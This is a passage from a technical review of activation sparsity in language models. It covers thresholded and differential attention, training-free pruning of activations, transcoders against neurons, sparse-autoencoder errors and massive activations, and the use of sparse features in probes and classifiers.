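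Changing one component at a time gives a better idea of what sparsity contributed. When You and colleagues added only the cut-offs to Gemma-2, without splitting the input, the training loss was clearly higher than for the dense model, and the gap was still growing after 80,000 steps. Sparse attention with the split gave a slightly lower loss than the dense model, and adding the sparse MLP blocks raised it again. The split therefore made up for much of the harm done by the cut-offs, which the researchers found surprising. The small gain from sparse attention could also come from the split rather than from ignoring irrelevant tokens. Testing this would require a control network with the split but no cut-off.

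Other groups' results support the same conclusion. You et al. list six language models that others had trained or fine-tuned so that 62 to 94 per cent of the activations in their MLP blocks were zero. All six lost quality, by 0.8 to 2.5 per cent, though each group used its own benchmarks. If the deleted values had been mostly noise, at least some of these models should have improved. But the losses were small, so most of the deleted values were not needed. None of these results measure performance on corrupted text, the closest equivalent of the noisy images.

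### Information in small activations

A threshold is only one way to favour large values. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one that makes neurons in the same block compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

The softmax turns the values into positive weights that sum to one and strongly favours the largest. Multiplying each value by its weight leaves a single strong neuron, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), almost unchanged, but shrinks every entry of (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter. This was meant to make neurons easier to understand by discouraging the network from spreading a feature over many of them.

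Three of the researchers looked at the texts on which a neuron was most active, without knowing which model it came from, and had one or two minutes to find a rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons and 35 per cent of ordinary ones. With 64 layers, the figures were 42 and 33 per cent. They tested 60 neurons of each kind per model size, so chance could easily explain the 64-layer difference. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when strongly active and several others when weakly active.

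Suppressing small values with SoLU alone made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Adding LayerNorm after SoLU, which subtracts the mean of the values and divides by their standard deviation, removed this loss in performance, probably in part by letting small values count again. For example, a feature might be spread over the first four of eight neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). SoLU reduces the ones to 0.18, but LayerNorm then rescales the vector to (1, 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1), so the two halves differ by 2. If the fifth neuron is also active with strength 4, it dominates the standard deviation, and the first four neurons differ from the three inactive ones by only 0.04. LayerNorm can therefore restore a spread-out feature to full strength only when no single neuron is strongly active.

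Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a trained model. One neuron responded to "left" and "right", particularly as descriptions of body parts. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by hand and found that, among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples came from before LayerNorm and which from after, so the count could be biased. LayerNorm may also have helped by keeping the values in a range that suits training, the original reason for adding it. Even so, the experiment suggests that small activations can matter, because a model that relied only on the large, understandable ones was considerably worse.

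### How softmax attention spreads its weight

Attention averages over tokens, and Bricken and colleagues point out that its response to noise is the opposite of an MLP block's. An attention head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier one. The head can pick out the one matching token if the query is clear, but if the query is noisy, a broad average over many tokens is a safer, though less precise, guess.

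Standard attention cannot leave irrelevant tokens out completely. It turns the match score $S_{ij}$ between tokens $i$ and $j$ into a weight

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{S_{ij}}}{\sum_t e^{S_{it}}}$$

which is never exactly zero. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and all others have a score of 0. In a text of 400 tokens, the relevant one gets 27 per cent of the weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens it gets 1.5 per cent, although its score has not changed.

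How much this matters depends on how much the irrelevant tokens' value vectors have in common. If the vectors are independent and of equal length, they largely cancel, and the relevant token's weighted vector is 7.4 times as long as the remaining noise at 400 tokens and 1.5 times as long at 10,000. A component that all the irrelevant tokens share does not cancel, and at 10,000 tokens it has 67 times the relevant token's weight in the average.

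The attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding et al., 2026) treats sinks as a defect. But having fewer sinks is not an improvement in itself, because the paper also cites work in which sinks hold surplus weight without affecting the values a head passes on, and other work that links sinks to keeping token vectors distinct in deep networks.

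### Subtracting noise or cutting it off

The Differential Transformer, which Ye and others introduced, computes two sets of attention weights and subtracts one from the other:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(S^{(1)}) - \lambda\,\mathrm{softmax}(S^{(2)})$$

The network learns $\lambda$ and both sets of scores. In the 400-token example, suppose the second set gives every token the same weight of 0.0025. With $\lambda$ at 0.73, the subtraction brings every irrelevant token to zero and leaves the relevant one at 0.27. The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common, including a component that averaging would preserve, but errors that are independent in the two sets add up. If both sets are equally noisy, the variance of the error grows by a factor of $1 + \lambda^2$.

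Threshold Differential Attention, or TDA, combines the subtraction with a cut-off. It scales queries and keys to length 1, so that each score $s_{ij}$ is a cosine, and computes

$$a_{ij} = \max(s_{ij} - \tau_i,\, 0)^2, \qquad \tau_i = \beta\sqrt{\frac{2\ln\big((i+1)/\kappa\big)}{d}}$$

where $i$ is the number of tokens visible so far, $d$ is the number of dimensions per head, and the experiments set $\beta$ and $\kappa$ to 1. The weights no longer have to sum to one. Apart from the constant $\kappa$, this is the universal threshold, with the noise level set to $1/\sqrt{d}$, the typical cosine between random vectors. With 64 dimensions, the cut-off is a cosine of 0.43 at 400 tokens and 0.51 at 4,000.

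The guarantee holds if the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with that standard deviation. An irrelevant token then passes the cut-off with probability at most $\kappa/(i+1)$. There are at most $i$ such tokens, so the expected number that pass is below $\kappa$, however long the text. A fixed cut-off has no such limit, because longer texts contain more accidental matches.

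Huang and colleagues also prove that if the two sets of scores have independent noise, the number of irrelevant tokens passing both cut-offs tends to zero as the text grows. This does not support their claim that the subtraction provides this benefit, because TDA subtracts one set from the other without requiring a token to pass both cut-offs. An irrelevant token that passes only the first cut-off keeps its full weight, and one that passes only the second gets a negative weight. With independent noise, the subtraction therefore lets in up to twice as many irrelevant tokens as a single set would. The subtraction can help only when the two sets share errors, and the theorem assumes they don't.

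Huang and colleagues trained models of 162 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. The models differed only in their attention. They also tested the models on four long-text tasks, three on summarisation and one on question answering. The last column below shows the average of the four scores, each out of 100.

| Attention | Difference from standard attention | Validation loss | Long-text average |
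|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | none | 3.120 | 7.5 |
| Scalable softmax | weights sharpen with length, no zeros | 3.137 | 8.0 |
| Differential softmax | subtraction, no zeros | 3.194 | 8.2 |
| ReLA | fixed cut-off at zero | 3.166 | 8.9 |
| Entmax | exact zeros, weights sum to one | 3.194 | 9.4 |
| Cut-off without subtraction | cut-off rises with length | 3.132 | 9.3 |
| TDA | cut-off rises with length, subtraction | 3.119 | 9.3 |

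On text of ordinary length, TDA set over 99 per cent of its weights to zero and predicted as well as softmax. The discarded weights therefore contributed little, but removing them did not improve prediction. The two were also nearly equal on multiple-choice questions, with average accuracies of 40.2 and 40.1 per cent. A variant that set no weights to zero had the best average, 40.7 per cent.

On long texts, all four methods with exact zeros did better than the three without. Scalable softmax serves as a control because it also adjusts to length but keeps every token, and it gained little. The subtraction made no difference once the rising cut-off was in place. These comparisons suggest that leaving out irrelevant tokens helps on long texts, but the evidence is thin because every score is very low and models this small can barely do the tasks.

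Retrieval tests gave larger differences. The researchers hid a short number at a random place in irrelevant text and asked the model for it. At 4,000 tokens, TDA found it in 15 of 100 trials and softmax in 6, a difference only slightly larger than chance might produce. At the same length, TDA's accuracy was 82 per cent with two hidden items and 20 per cent with four, while softmax's was zero in both cases. The figures are erratic, since TDA did far better with two items than with one, and better with two items at 4,000 tokens than at 1,000.

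A single strong match in a long irrelevant text is also the case that most favours thresholding before averaging. The proof that TDA stays focused in long texts assumes a fixed limit on the number of relevant tokens above the cut-off. If the evidence is spread weakly across hundreds of tokens, the same cut-off could delete all of it, as it did the feature of strength 0.5 in the earlier example. Huang and colleagues mention the related risk that a head contributes nothing when no token passes the cut-off.

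TDA's better retrieval could also come from adapting faster than softmax to longer texts, rather than from removing noise, because the models got only 500 extra training steps to adapt. Training both on long texts from the start would test this. A direct test of noise removal would keep the hidden number in place, replace the irrelevant text around it with other irrelevant text, and measure how much each head's output changes. If the cut-off works as the theory describes, the output should change less under TDA than under softmax, even when both models give the right answer.

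## What is lost when small activations are removed from a finished model

Removing small activations from a finished dense model is a better test of what they contain than training a model with sparse activations, because the finished model cannot adapt to losing them. If the small values are noise, deleting them should leave the model's predictions as good as before or improve them. If the predictions get worse, the deleted values may have been useful, or the later layers may fail on activations unlike any they received in training.

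### Choosing the cut-off

Most current language models use a gated MLP block, which computes

$$y = W_{down}\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,x) \odot W_{up}\,x\big)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and $\sigma$ is one of the smooth functions that have replaced ReLU. Each neuron's activation is the product of a gate value and an "up" value. Researchers have tried applying thresholds to the gate values, the up values, their product and the input $x$.

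*CATS* (2024) applies its threshold to gate values, setting the cut-off so that a chosen percentage of the gate values collected from sample text fall below it. But a neuron with a small gate value can still be strongly active. For example, a cut-off of 0.2 would remove a neuron with a gate value of 0.1 and an up value of 30, whose activation is 3, while keeping one with a gate value of 1 and an up value of 0.5, whose activation is only 0.5.

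*CHESS* (2024) makes the broader objection that percentiles describe the activations without measuring how removing them affects the model. A sensitivity-aware method from 2026 still thresholds the gate, but sets each layer's cut-off by estimating how much the block's output would change. It did better than the percentile rule at equal sparsity. *COUNTDOWN* (2025) treats the block's output as a weighted sum and looks for negligible weights. This approach preserved performance up to 29.4 per cent better than CATS.

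*Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (Liu, Ponnusamy et al., 2024) introduced TEAL, which applies hard thresholding to the inputs of all seven weight matrices in a transformer layer, including the four in the attention block. Each cut-off is again a percentile from generic text, but a search chooses a different percentage for each matrix. The search starts with no sparsity, tries a small increase for each matrix separately, and keeps the one that changes the layer's output least. It repeats this until the layer reaches the target sparsity.

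In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) used top-p thresholding, which needs no sample text. For each vector, it keeps the largest entries until their absolute values add up to a fraction $p$ of the total. With $p$ at 0.8, it keeps the first two entries of (5, 3, 1, 0.6, 0.4) but four of the five in (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). They then looked for the critical sparsity, the highest percentage of zeros at which a model retains at least 99 per cent of its dense accuracy.

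None of these rules estimates a noise level, as Donoho's threshold does. They delete whatever is small.

### Accuracy after deletion

Small entries make up very little of a vector even when all of them are informative. For normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, deleting the smallest fraction $p$ removes a share

$$p - 2t\,\varphi(t)$$

of the squared length, where $t$ is the cut-off and $\varphi$ is the normal density. Liu and colleagues found that the inputs to attention and MLP blocks have roughly this distribution. The table compares the formula with TEAL's average scores on six benchmarks.

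| Entries deleted | Squared length removed (normal values) | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 70B | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Llama-2 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.1 | 80.4 | 56.5 | 62.0 | 72.7 | 67.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 67.7 | 80.2 | 56.4 | 62.2 | 72.7 | 66.6 |
| 40% | 3.5% | 66.2 | 79.3 | 55.5 | 61.3 | 72.6 | 65.5 |
| 50% | 7.1% | 63.4 | 78.3 | 54.3 | 60.4 | 72.0 | 64.2 |
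| 65% | 16.8% | 53.0 | 73.1 | 48.2 | 55.7 | 69.3 | 58.9 |

Deleting 25 per cent of the values hardly changes the vector, so the tiny losses in that row are weak evidence about whether the deleted values were noise. The losses at 50 and 65 per cent are larger, and they grow with the squared length removed.

Two of the sparse models scored slightly higher than their dense versions. Llama-2 13B gained 0.2 points at 25 per cent sparsity, and Llama-2 70B gained 0.02. These gains are probably chance, because perplexity, a more sensitive measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 4.50 to 4.51 in the 13B model and from 3.12 to 3.13 in the 70B model. Perplexity rose in all six models at every level of sparsity. If the small activations had been mostly noise, removing them should have lowered perplexity in at least one case.

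The drop in scores also varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With half the entries deleted, Llama-3 8B fell from 49.8 to 38.1 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only from 80.8 to 78.9 on PIQA, where the model picks which of two solutions to an everyday problem would work. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since guessing earns 50 on PIQA and almost nothing on GSM8K. A maths solution also takes many tokens, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong.

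Within a layer, TEAL could delete the largest share of the neuron activations, a smaller share of the gate's input and the smallest share of the up matrix's input. Neuron activations have a sharper peak at zero and heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a Laplace distribution fits them better. If they follow one exactly, deleting the smallest half removes only 3.3 per cent of the activation vector's squared length. In Llama-3 70B, TEAL's search deleted 80 to 90 per cent of the attention heads' outputs in the middle layers, but 50 to 60 per cent in the first and last layers.

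Thresholding also did much more harm when it included the first few tokens of the text, probably because many attention heads use them as sinks. Thresholding all the tokens after those did about as little harm as thresholding only the second half of the text. TEAL therefore did not threshold the first few tokens in its evaluation.

### Do larger models contain more noise?

Szatkowski and colleagues found that critical sparsity tends to rise with model size. These are their results for Gemma 3 before instruction tuning, as percentages of entries deleted:

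| Model | MLP input | Gate values | Up values | Neuron activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 28.5 | 22.8 | 33.0 | 50.2 |
| 4B | 34.6 | 28.5 | 39.7 | 58.6 |
| 12B | 43.0 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 69.5 |
| 27B | 50.8 | 53.0 | 42.0 | 74.1 |

The trend is less regular in other model families. For neuron activations in Qwen2.5, critical sparsity was 71 per cent at 3 billion parameters, 61 per cent at 7 billion and 66 per cent at 32 billion.

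Their explanation is that larger models have a longer tail of neurons that contribute little. But critical sparsity depends on how many answers change, and the same disturbance may change fewer answers in a larger model because its top answer leads by a wider margin. Liu and colleagues' perplexity figures support this second explanation. Deleting half the entries raised perplexity by 14 per cent in Llama-3 8B and by 47 per cent in Llama-3 70B, although the larger model lost fewer points on the benchmarks.

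Critical sparsity also varied between tasks with no clear pattern, although models generally tolerated more deletion on tasks where they were more accurate. Szatkowski and colleagues therefore warn against tuning cut-offs on one dataset and using them on another.

The one apparent benefit was a modest improvement on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, by the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B at moderate sparsity. On MMLU-Redux, a knowledge test, the same model got worse faster than the ordinary version as sparsity increased, because removing activations made its answers longer and many ran past the length limit. The gain on a single task could be chance, or a side effect of disturbing the model in any way. Adding random errors of the same size would separate those possibilities from noise removal.

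### Pruned neurons against learned features

Thresholding keeps the model's own neurons, while other methods learn new features. For MLP blocks, the usual method is a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is trained to predict the block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with MLP blocks that keep only their most active neurons.

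The pruning was far more severe than TEAL's. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, and the experiments kept only 32, 64 or 128 of them on each token. With no other change to the model, the squared error in the block's output exceeded the output's variance, so replacing the output with a constant would have been more accurate.

Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single linear map to correct each pruned output. With this correction, the model's next-token probabilities stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the transcoders reproduced the block's output more accurately. A linear map cannot restore information that pruning destroyed, so much of the initial damage must have come from outputs of the wrong size or direction, which later layers could not handle, rather than from missing information.

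Adding more terms to the correction improved the reconstruction but not the predictions, so some of what a transcoder reproduces seems to make little difference to the model's behaviour. This is the closest thing to noise in these experiments. However, the comparison between neurons and transcoders was uneven, because the linear map was trained directly to match the original predictions, while the transcoders were used ready-made. Giving the transcoders the same extra training would show how much of the neurons' advantage came from that training.

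A second measure, which compares Jacobians, avoids this problem because it involves no learned correction. The Jacobian of an MLP block lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In late layers, the Jacobian of the pruned neurons matched the full block's at least as well as the transcoder's did. However, transcoders from the public Gemma Scope collection scored better than neurons at tracing a prediction back through the network.

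#### Probing one unit at a time

Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained probes on 113 classification tasks. Each probe used only the unit that best separated the training examples. They measured AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean AUC was 0.856 for neurons and 0.845 for transcoder features. The neurons were dense, with no top-k step, so the result does not show that deleting small activations helps a probe.

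In a second comparison, they split each neuron into two units, one for its positive values and one for its negative values. The neurons' mean AUC rose to 0.883, compared with 0.843 for the transcoder. Splitting by sign is a threshold at zero, and it seems to help because a neuron's positive and negative values often respond to different things. It also doubles the number of units to choose from. When the probes could use 16 units, the gap narrowed to 0.925 for neurons and 0.911 for the transcoder. Both methods benefited from choosing the best layer for each task by its test score.

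Transcoders were better at isolating specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the researchers chose the best single unit and checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6 per cent of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. The neurons still had a mean AUC of 0.988 at detecting the pairs, so a unit can separate a phrase from near misses while responding more strongly to other text.

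The transcoder's advantage on phrases depended on how it was trained. In Qwen3-4B, a transcoder with nested dictionaries matched the phrase in 21.7 per cent of cases, while a plain TopK transcoder matched it in 2.6 per cent, although the two had similar AUCs.

#### Features that are really neurons

Many transcoder features were near-copies of single neurons. In a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3, these copies made up 58 per cent of all feature activity in the 1B model and 83 per cent in the 27B model. They were much rarer in early layers.

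The features that copied neurons were also the most reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two TopK transcoders with a million features each, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. The layer has 20,480 neurons after splitting by sign, and almost half of the matched features were copies of neurons. Other features tended to stay close to their random starting directions, as in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues froze. In JumpReLU transcoders with 262,000 features, by contrast, about 67,000 features had a match, and most of them were not copies of neurons. Learned features can therefore be reproducible without copying neurons, though it is unclear what these features represent.

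Neurons' weak activations are still hard for a person to interpret. A language model could tell two neurons apart from their strongest examples about as well as two transcoder features. With examples from the whole range of activity, it did noticeably worse on neurons than on features. In Gemma 3 4B, three neurons that each had several meanings responded to a prompt about the colour red, while a transcoder combined two to four neurons into a feature for red alone. A neuron's weak activation may look like noise but still be part of such a combination.

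### What a sparse autoencoder leaves behind

An SAE also discards whatever its active latents fail to reproduce. Later work on trained SAEs contradicts Yun and colleagues' assumption that this remainder is small random noise.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear map from the original activation can predict much of an SAE's reconstruction error, so that part of the error is not noise independent of the activation. But the error could be predictable even if no features were missing. For example, if an SAE shrank every activation by 10 per cent, the error would be a tenth of the activation, which a linear map predicts perfectly. Dividing the output by 0.9 would then restore the original activation.

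In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) affects a model's predictions. He replaced activations in GPT-2 with their SAE reconstructions, and separately with random vectors at the same distance from the original. The reconstructions changed the predictions considerably more, so the SAE's errors were more harmful than random errors of the same size.

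Suppose an SAE misses one feature of strength 1 in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Its error has length 1 and lies entirely along that feature. A random error of the same length has a component of only about 0.03 along any one feature. A network that suppresses weak interference could remove most of the random error, but it cannot restore a completely missing feature. This is one plausible reason for Gurnee's result, though consistent shrinkage could also contribute.

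Structured error matters even more after averaging over tokens, because averaging shrinks only the random part of the error. A structured error that is small compared with the noise on one token can therefore dominate the averaged vector for a text.

### Massive activations

Reconstruction scores can hide such errors because a few very large values dominate the average. Early MLP layers in many models write values far larger than all others into a few dimensions, usually on the first token, where they create attention sinks. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these massive activations can put up to 99.9 per cent of the variance in a middle layer along the first principal component.

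If that direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, the unexplained fraction for the whole activation is

$$U_{total} = w\,U_1 + (1 - w)\,U_{rest}$$

where $U_1$ is the unexplained fraction along the main direction and $U_{rest}$ is the fraction in all the others. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the other directions held about 0.11 per cent of the variance. An SAE failed to explain 33 per cent of it, but 33 per cent of 0.11 per cent is only 0.04 per cent. The standard score was therefore 99.96 per cent of variance explained, with a third of the variation outside the main direction missing.

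Massive activations also distort measurements of which latents are important. A TopK SAE can split one direction between two latents whose other components cancel. For example, an activation of (10, 0), where the first coordinate is the massive direction, could be the sum of latents along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with strength 6.25. If a researcher deletes the first latent to measure its importance, the result is (5, −3.75), which has a large false signal in the second coordinate.

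Delisle and Tan found evidence of this cancellation in trained SAEs. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 latents whose deletion did the most harm had no match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In four models, deleting only the part of each important latent outside the massive direction reproduced 88 to 100 per cent of the average harm from deleting the whole latent. In GPT-2, penalising the sum of the latents, which discourages such splitting, raised the share of top latents with a match from 6 to 95 per cent.

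Their remedy is to subtract the main direction before encoding and add it back after decoding. With the same limit of 64 latents, this reduced the error in the other directions by 34 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models tested. The gain in Qwen was large partly because, whenever a massive activation occurred, a standard SAE with top-k thresholding used about 63 of its 64 latents on the main direction, whose value hardly depends on the text.

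The massive value is irrelevant to what the text means, but the model can't work without it because its attention heads rely on it.

This distortion does not affect every SAE. In the first Gemma Scope collection, error outside the main direction was only slightly larger than the total score implied, and some developers avoid the problem by normalising activations or leaving out extreme ones. The repair also made little difference to text classification, changing average accuracy across four tasks with 20 latents by less than one percentage point in every model.

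### Sparser activations on harder inputs

The experiments so far impose sparsity on activations, but activations also vary in sparsity without intervention. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies how this variation relates to the difficulty of the input. Its main measure is the share of an activation's squared length that comes from the largest 5 or 10 per cent of its entries. A high share means that a few entries dominate, even if none of the others is zero.

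The last layer's activation on the last token of a prompt, just before the model answers, was more concentrated for harder maths problems, multiple-choice questions with more wrong options, passages that contradicted what the model had learned, and longer texts. In Qwen2.5-7B, concentration rose with each of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, a set of maths problems. The pattern is clear in averages but noisy for single examples, and much weaker in the middle layers.

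Prompt length may explain part of this, because adding options makes a prompt longer and harder maths problems often take more words to state. This objection applies less to the contradictory passages, where the share in the top 5 per cent of entries rose by about 0.06.

To study the effect of familiarity, Jin and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial set of facts and rules. In the largest, with 1.3 billion parameters, the top 5 per cent of activation entries accounted for 30.3 per cent of the squared length for memorised facts, 30.5 per cent for familiar combinations of rules and 30.8 per cent for unfamiliar ones. These differences are very small, and smaller models showed no consistent pattern. None of the activations was sparse in the usual sense, since the top 5 per cent of normally distributed values would account for 28 per cent.

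The share changed more during training. It rose from about 27.5 to 31.8 per cent as the model learned the task, then fell back to 27.8 per cent while accuracy stayed at around 75 per cent. Jin and colleagues conclude that a model first relies on a few strong features and later spreads well-learned material over many.

Jin and colleagues found that activations were densest on the material the model knew best, the opposite of what would be expected if sparser activations were cleaner. Even when an activation is concentrated in a few entries, the rest do not seem to be expendable. Szatkowski and colleagues found that models generally tolerated less deletion on tasks where they were less accurate, although these deletions were inside MLP blocks and not in the final activation.

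Removing small entries from the final activation is a particular problem with top-p thresholding, which deletes more entries from more concentrated vectors. The final activation is most concentrated on the inputs that are hardest for the model, so top-p would delete the most entries on those inputs.

Concentration can still be useful as a signal of difficulty. Jin and colleagues used it to choose worked examples for a prompt that matched the question in difficulty. This method scored 76.6 per cent on MATH-500, seven problems more than an existing method, which scored 75.2 per cent.

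### Deletion as a detector of unfamiliar images

Deleting small activations seemed to help image classifiers detect images unlike any in their training data. Djurisic and colleagues introduced a method for this, activation shaping (ASH), in 2022. For each image, ASH sets most of the activations in a late layer to zero and adjusts the rest. It then computes a score that is high when the classifier responds strongly to one of its known classes, and a low score marks the image as unfamiliar. This separated familiar from unfamiliar images much better than the same score computed from unaltered activations.

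One version of ASH multiplies the surviving values by

$$\exp(s_1 / s_2)$$

where $s_1$ is the sum of all the activations before deletion and $s_2$ is the sum of those that remain. If the survivors hold half of the total, the factor is 7.4. If they hold 80 per cent, it is only 3.5. An image with widely spread activity therefore gets a larger boost than one with concentrated activity. If unfamiliar images produce more concentrated activations, as unfamiliar questions do in language models, the boost would widen the gap between the two groups.

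Xu and colleagues later tested the deletion and the rescaling separately, and found that deletion made detection worse while rescaling improved it. Their method computes a similar scaling factor but keeps all the activations. The small values were informative because their sum helps to set the factor.

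## Sparse codes against dense activations in probes and classifiers

A probe has a single task, so anything in an activation that is irrelevant to that task is noise, which makes probes a convenient test of whether sparsity removes noise. A probe on SAE latents has no information that a dense probe lacks, but it could need fewer training examples. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 weights, some of which will fit chance patterns in the training set, while a probe on 16 well-chosen latents has only 16. Several early studies reported an advantage for sparse features. How much of that advantage remains depends largely on how each probe combines the tokens of a text.

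### Early gains and their baselines

Liu, Jiao and Anderson (2023), in *Sparsify-then-Classify*, built text classifiers from the neurons or residual streams of six models, the largest being GPT2-XL. Their method first pools activations across tokens by taking the average, the maximum or the value on one token. It then trains a probe on each layer, ranks the neurons by their squared weights in that probe, and keeps the top ones until they account for a chosen share of the total squared weight. A final classifier uses the neurons kept from all layers. The method therefore keeps the same neurons for every text, whereas an SAE activates different latents on every token.

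The baseline, a classifier on the last layer's activation for a single token, averaged 89.1 per cent accuracy on film reviews over the six models. The best single-layer probe raised this to 91.4 per cent, and selecting neurons and joining the layers raised it to 92.1. On a set of sexist and non-sexist posts, the corresponding F1 scores were 68.3, 72.4 and 75.5. On both tasks, more than half of the gain came from a better choice of layer and pooling. The rest came from joining layers, because within one layer the selected neurons did no better than a probe on all the layer's neurons. Deleting the other neurons may have made the joined classifier easier to train, but these results don't show that those neurons were noise.

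In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported preliminary work at Anthropic on telling harmful prompts about bioweapons from harmless ones. They trained logistic regression on SAE latents and on raw activations from a middle layer. For each latent and each dimension of the raw activations, they took either the value on the last token or the maximum over the prompt.

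With the maximum, latents did as well as raw activations or slightly better on prompts written by a language model. On prompts written by people, the last token worked better than the maximum, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents in the larger of the two models. The clearest gain was on machine-written prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or into encodings such as base64, where latents had an AUC of 0.96 and raw activations 0.90. In one example, writing a harmless question about pneumonia in heavily misspelled shorthand changed the label given by the raw-activation classifier but not the one given by the latent classifier. Sparsity may therefore help with garbled words, though one example is weak evidence.

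Decision trees, which test one coordinate at a time, did better on SAE latents than on raw activations, as one would expect if the SAE had put a concept into a single coordinate. Logistic regression, which can combine many coordinates, beat both kinds of tree. A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error performed about as well as one trained on the latents, so the part the SAE discarded was not noise for this task. The proposed explanation is shrinkage, which leaves a faint copy of each active feature in the error.

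Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported the most favourable results. They used ready-made SAEs with about 100 active latents per token to detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), harmful prompts and toxic text in five languages. They summed the latents $f_t$ over all $n$ tokens and then made the result binary:

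$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{n} f_t, \qquad B_i = \begin{cases} 1 & F_i > 1 \\ 0 & F_i \le 1 \end{cases}$$

A logistic regression on $B$ had F1 scores above 0.8, beating both a probe on the last token's raw activation and a classifier based on word counts. When the researchers instead kept only the strongest latents on each token, keeping 50 worked better than keeping 20, so the stricter cut-off lost something useful.

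The last-token probe is a weak baseline for comparison with a sum over all tokens. An insult in the first sentence of a long comment adds to the sum directly, but it affects the last token's activation only if the model's attention heads carry the information there. The binarised sum also depends on text length. A latent with a value of 0.1 on every token exceeds the cut-off in a text of 20 tokens but not in a text of five. If toxic comments tend to be shorter than harmless ones, the classifier could use length to tell them apart.

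### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. These include deciding whether a phrase contains "living room", whether a headline made the front page, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. In the main experiments, every probe used only the last token of the prompt, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

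An SAE with a million latents offers far more than a probe needs, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose $k$ of them. With $T_1$ and $T_0$ as the training examples of the two classes and $z_{ji}$ as the value of latent $i$ on example $j$, they kept the latents with the largest difference between class averages:

$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{j\in T_1} z_{ji} - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{j\in T_0} z_{ji}\right|$$

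They then trained logistic regression on the chosen latents, with a penalty on the sum of the weights. They used 16 latents for probes that a person could inspect and 128 for accuracy. The dense baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

With so many methods and settings, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. To guard against this, Kantamneni and colleagues chose a method for each dataset by validation score alone and recorded only that method's test score. They did this once with just the dense methods and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the average test score. Adding them can also lower the average, when an SAE probe has the best validation score but does worse on the test set than the dense method it replaced.

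With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. This is unsurprising, because a dense probe trained on plenty of clean data leaves little room for improvement. The researchers expected SAE probes to help more in four harder conditions.

They tested scarce data by cutting the training set to as few as two examples, and class imbalance by varying the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 per cent. SAE probes did not meaningfully raise the average at any setting in either series, although the rule picked them for up to 40 datasets. Some of those picks were ties, which the rule settled in favour of the SAE. With very few examples, several methods often had a perfect validation score.

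For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels at random. Validation labels would be wrong too, so they dropped the selection rule and compared dense logistic regression with one SAE probe, which used 128 of about 16,000 latents. The SAE probe again had no advantage on average, and it performed poorly as the share of wrong labels grew.

One likely reason is that useful latents are hardest to identify when labels are noisy or data is scarce, which is where sparsity was supposed to help most. Suppose there are 16,384 independent latents, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and 1,024 training examples in two equal classes. The difference between class averages then has a standard error of $0.0625\sigma$ for each latent. A useless latent needs a difference of about $0.17\sigma$ to get into the top 128 by luck. A useful latent with a true difference of $0.3\sigma$ exceeds that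 threshold 98 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, its expected difference falls to a fifth, $0.06\sigma$, and it gets in only about 4 per cent of the time. Wrong labels also make a dense probe worse, but it has no selection step that could discard a useful direction completely. The same argument applies to scarce data, which increases the standard error.

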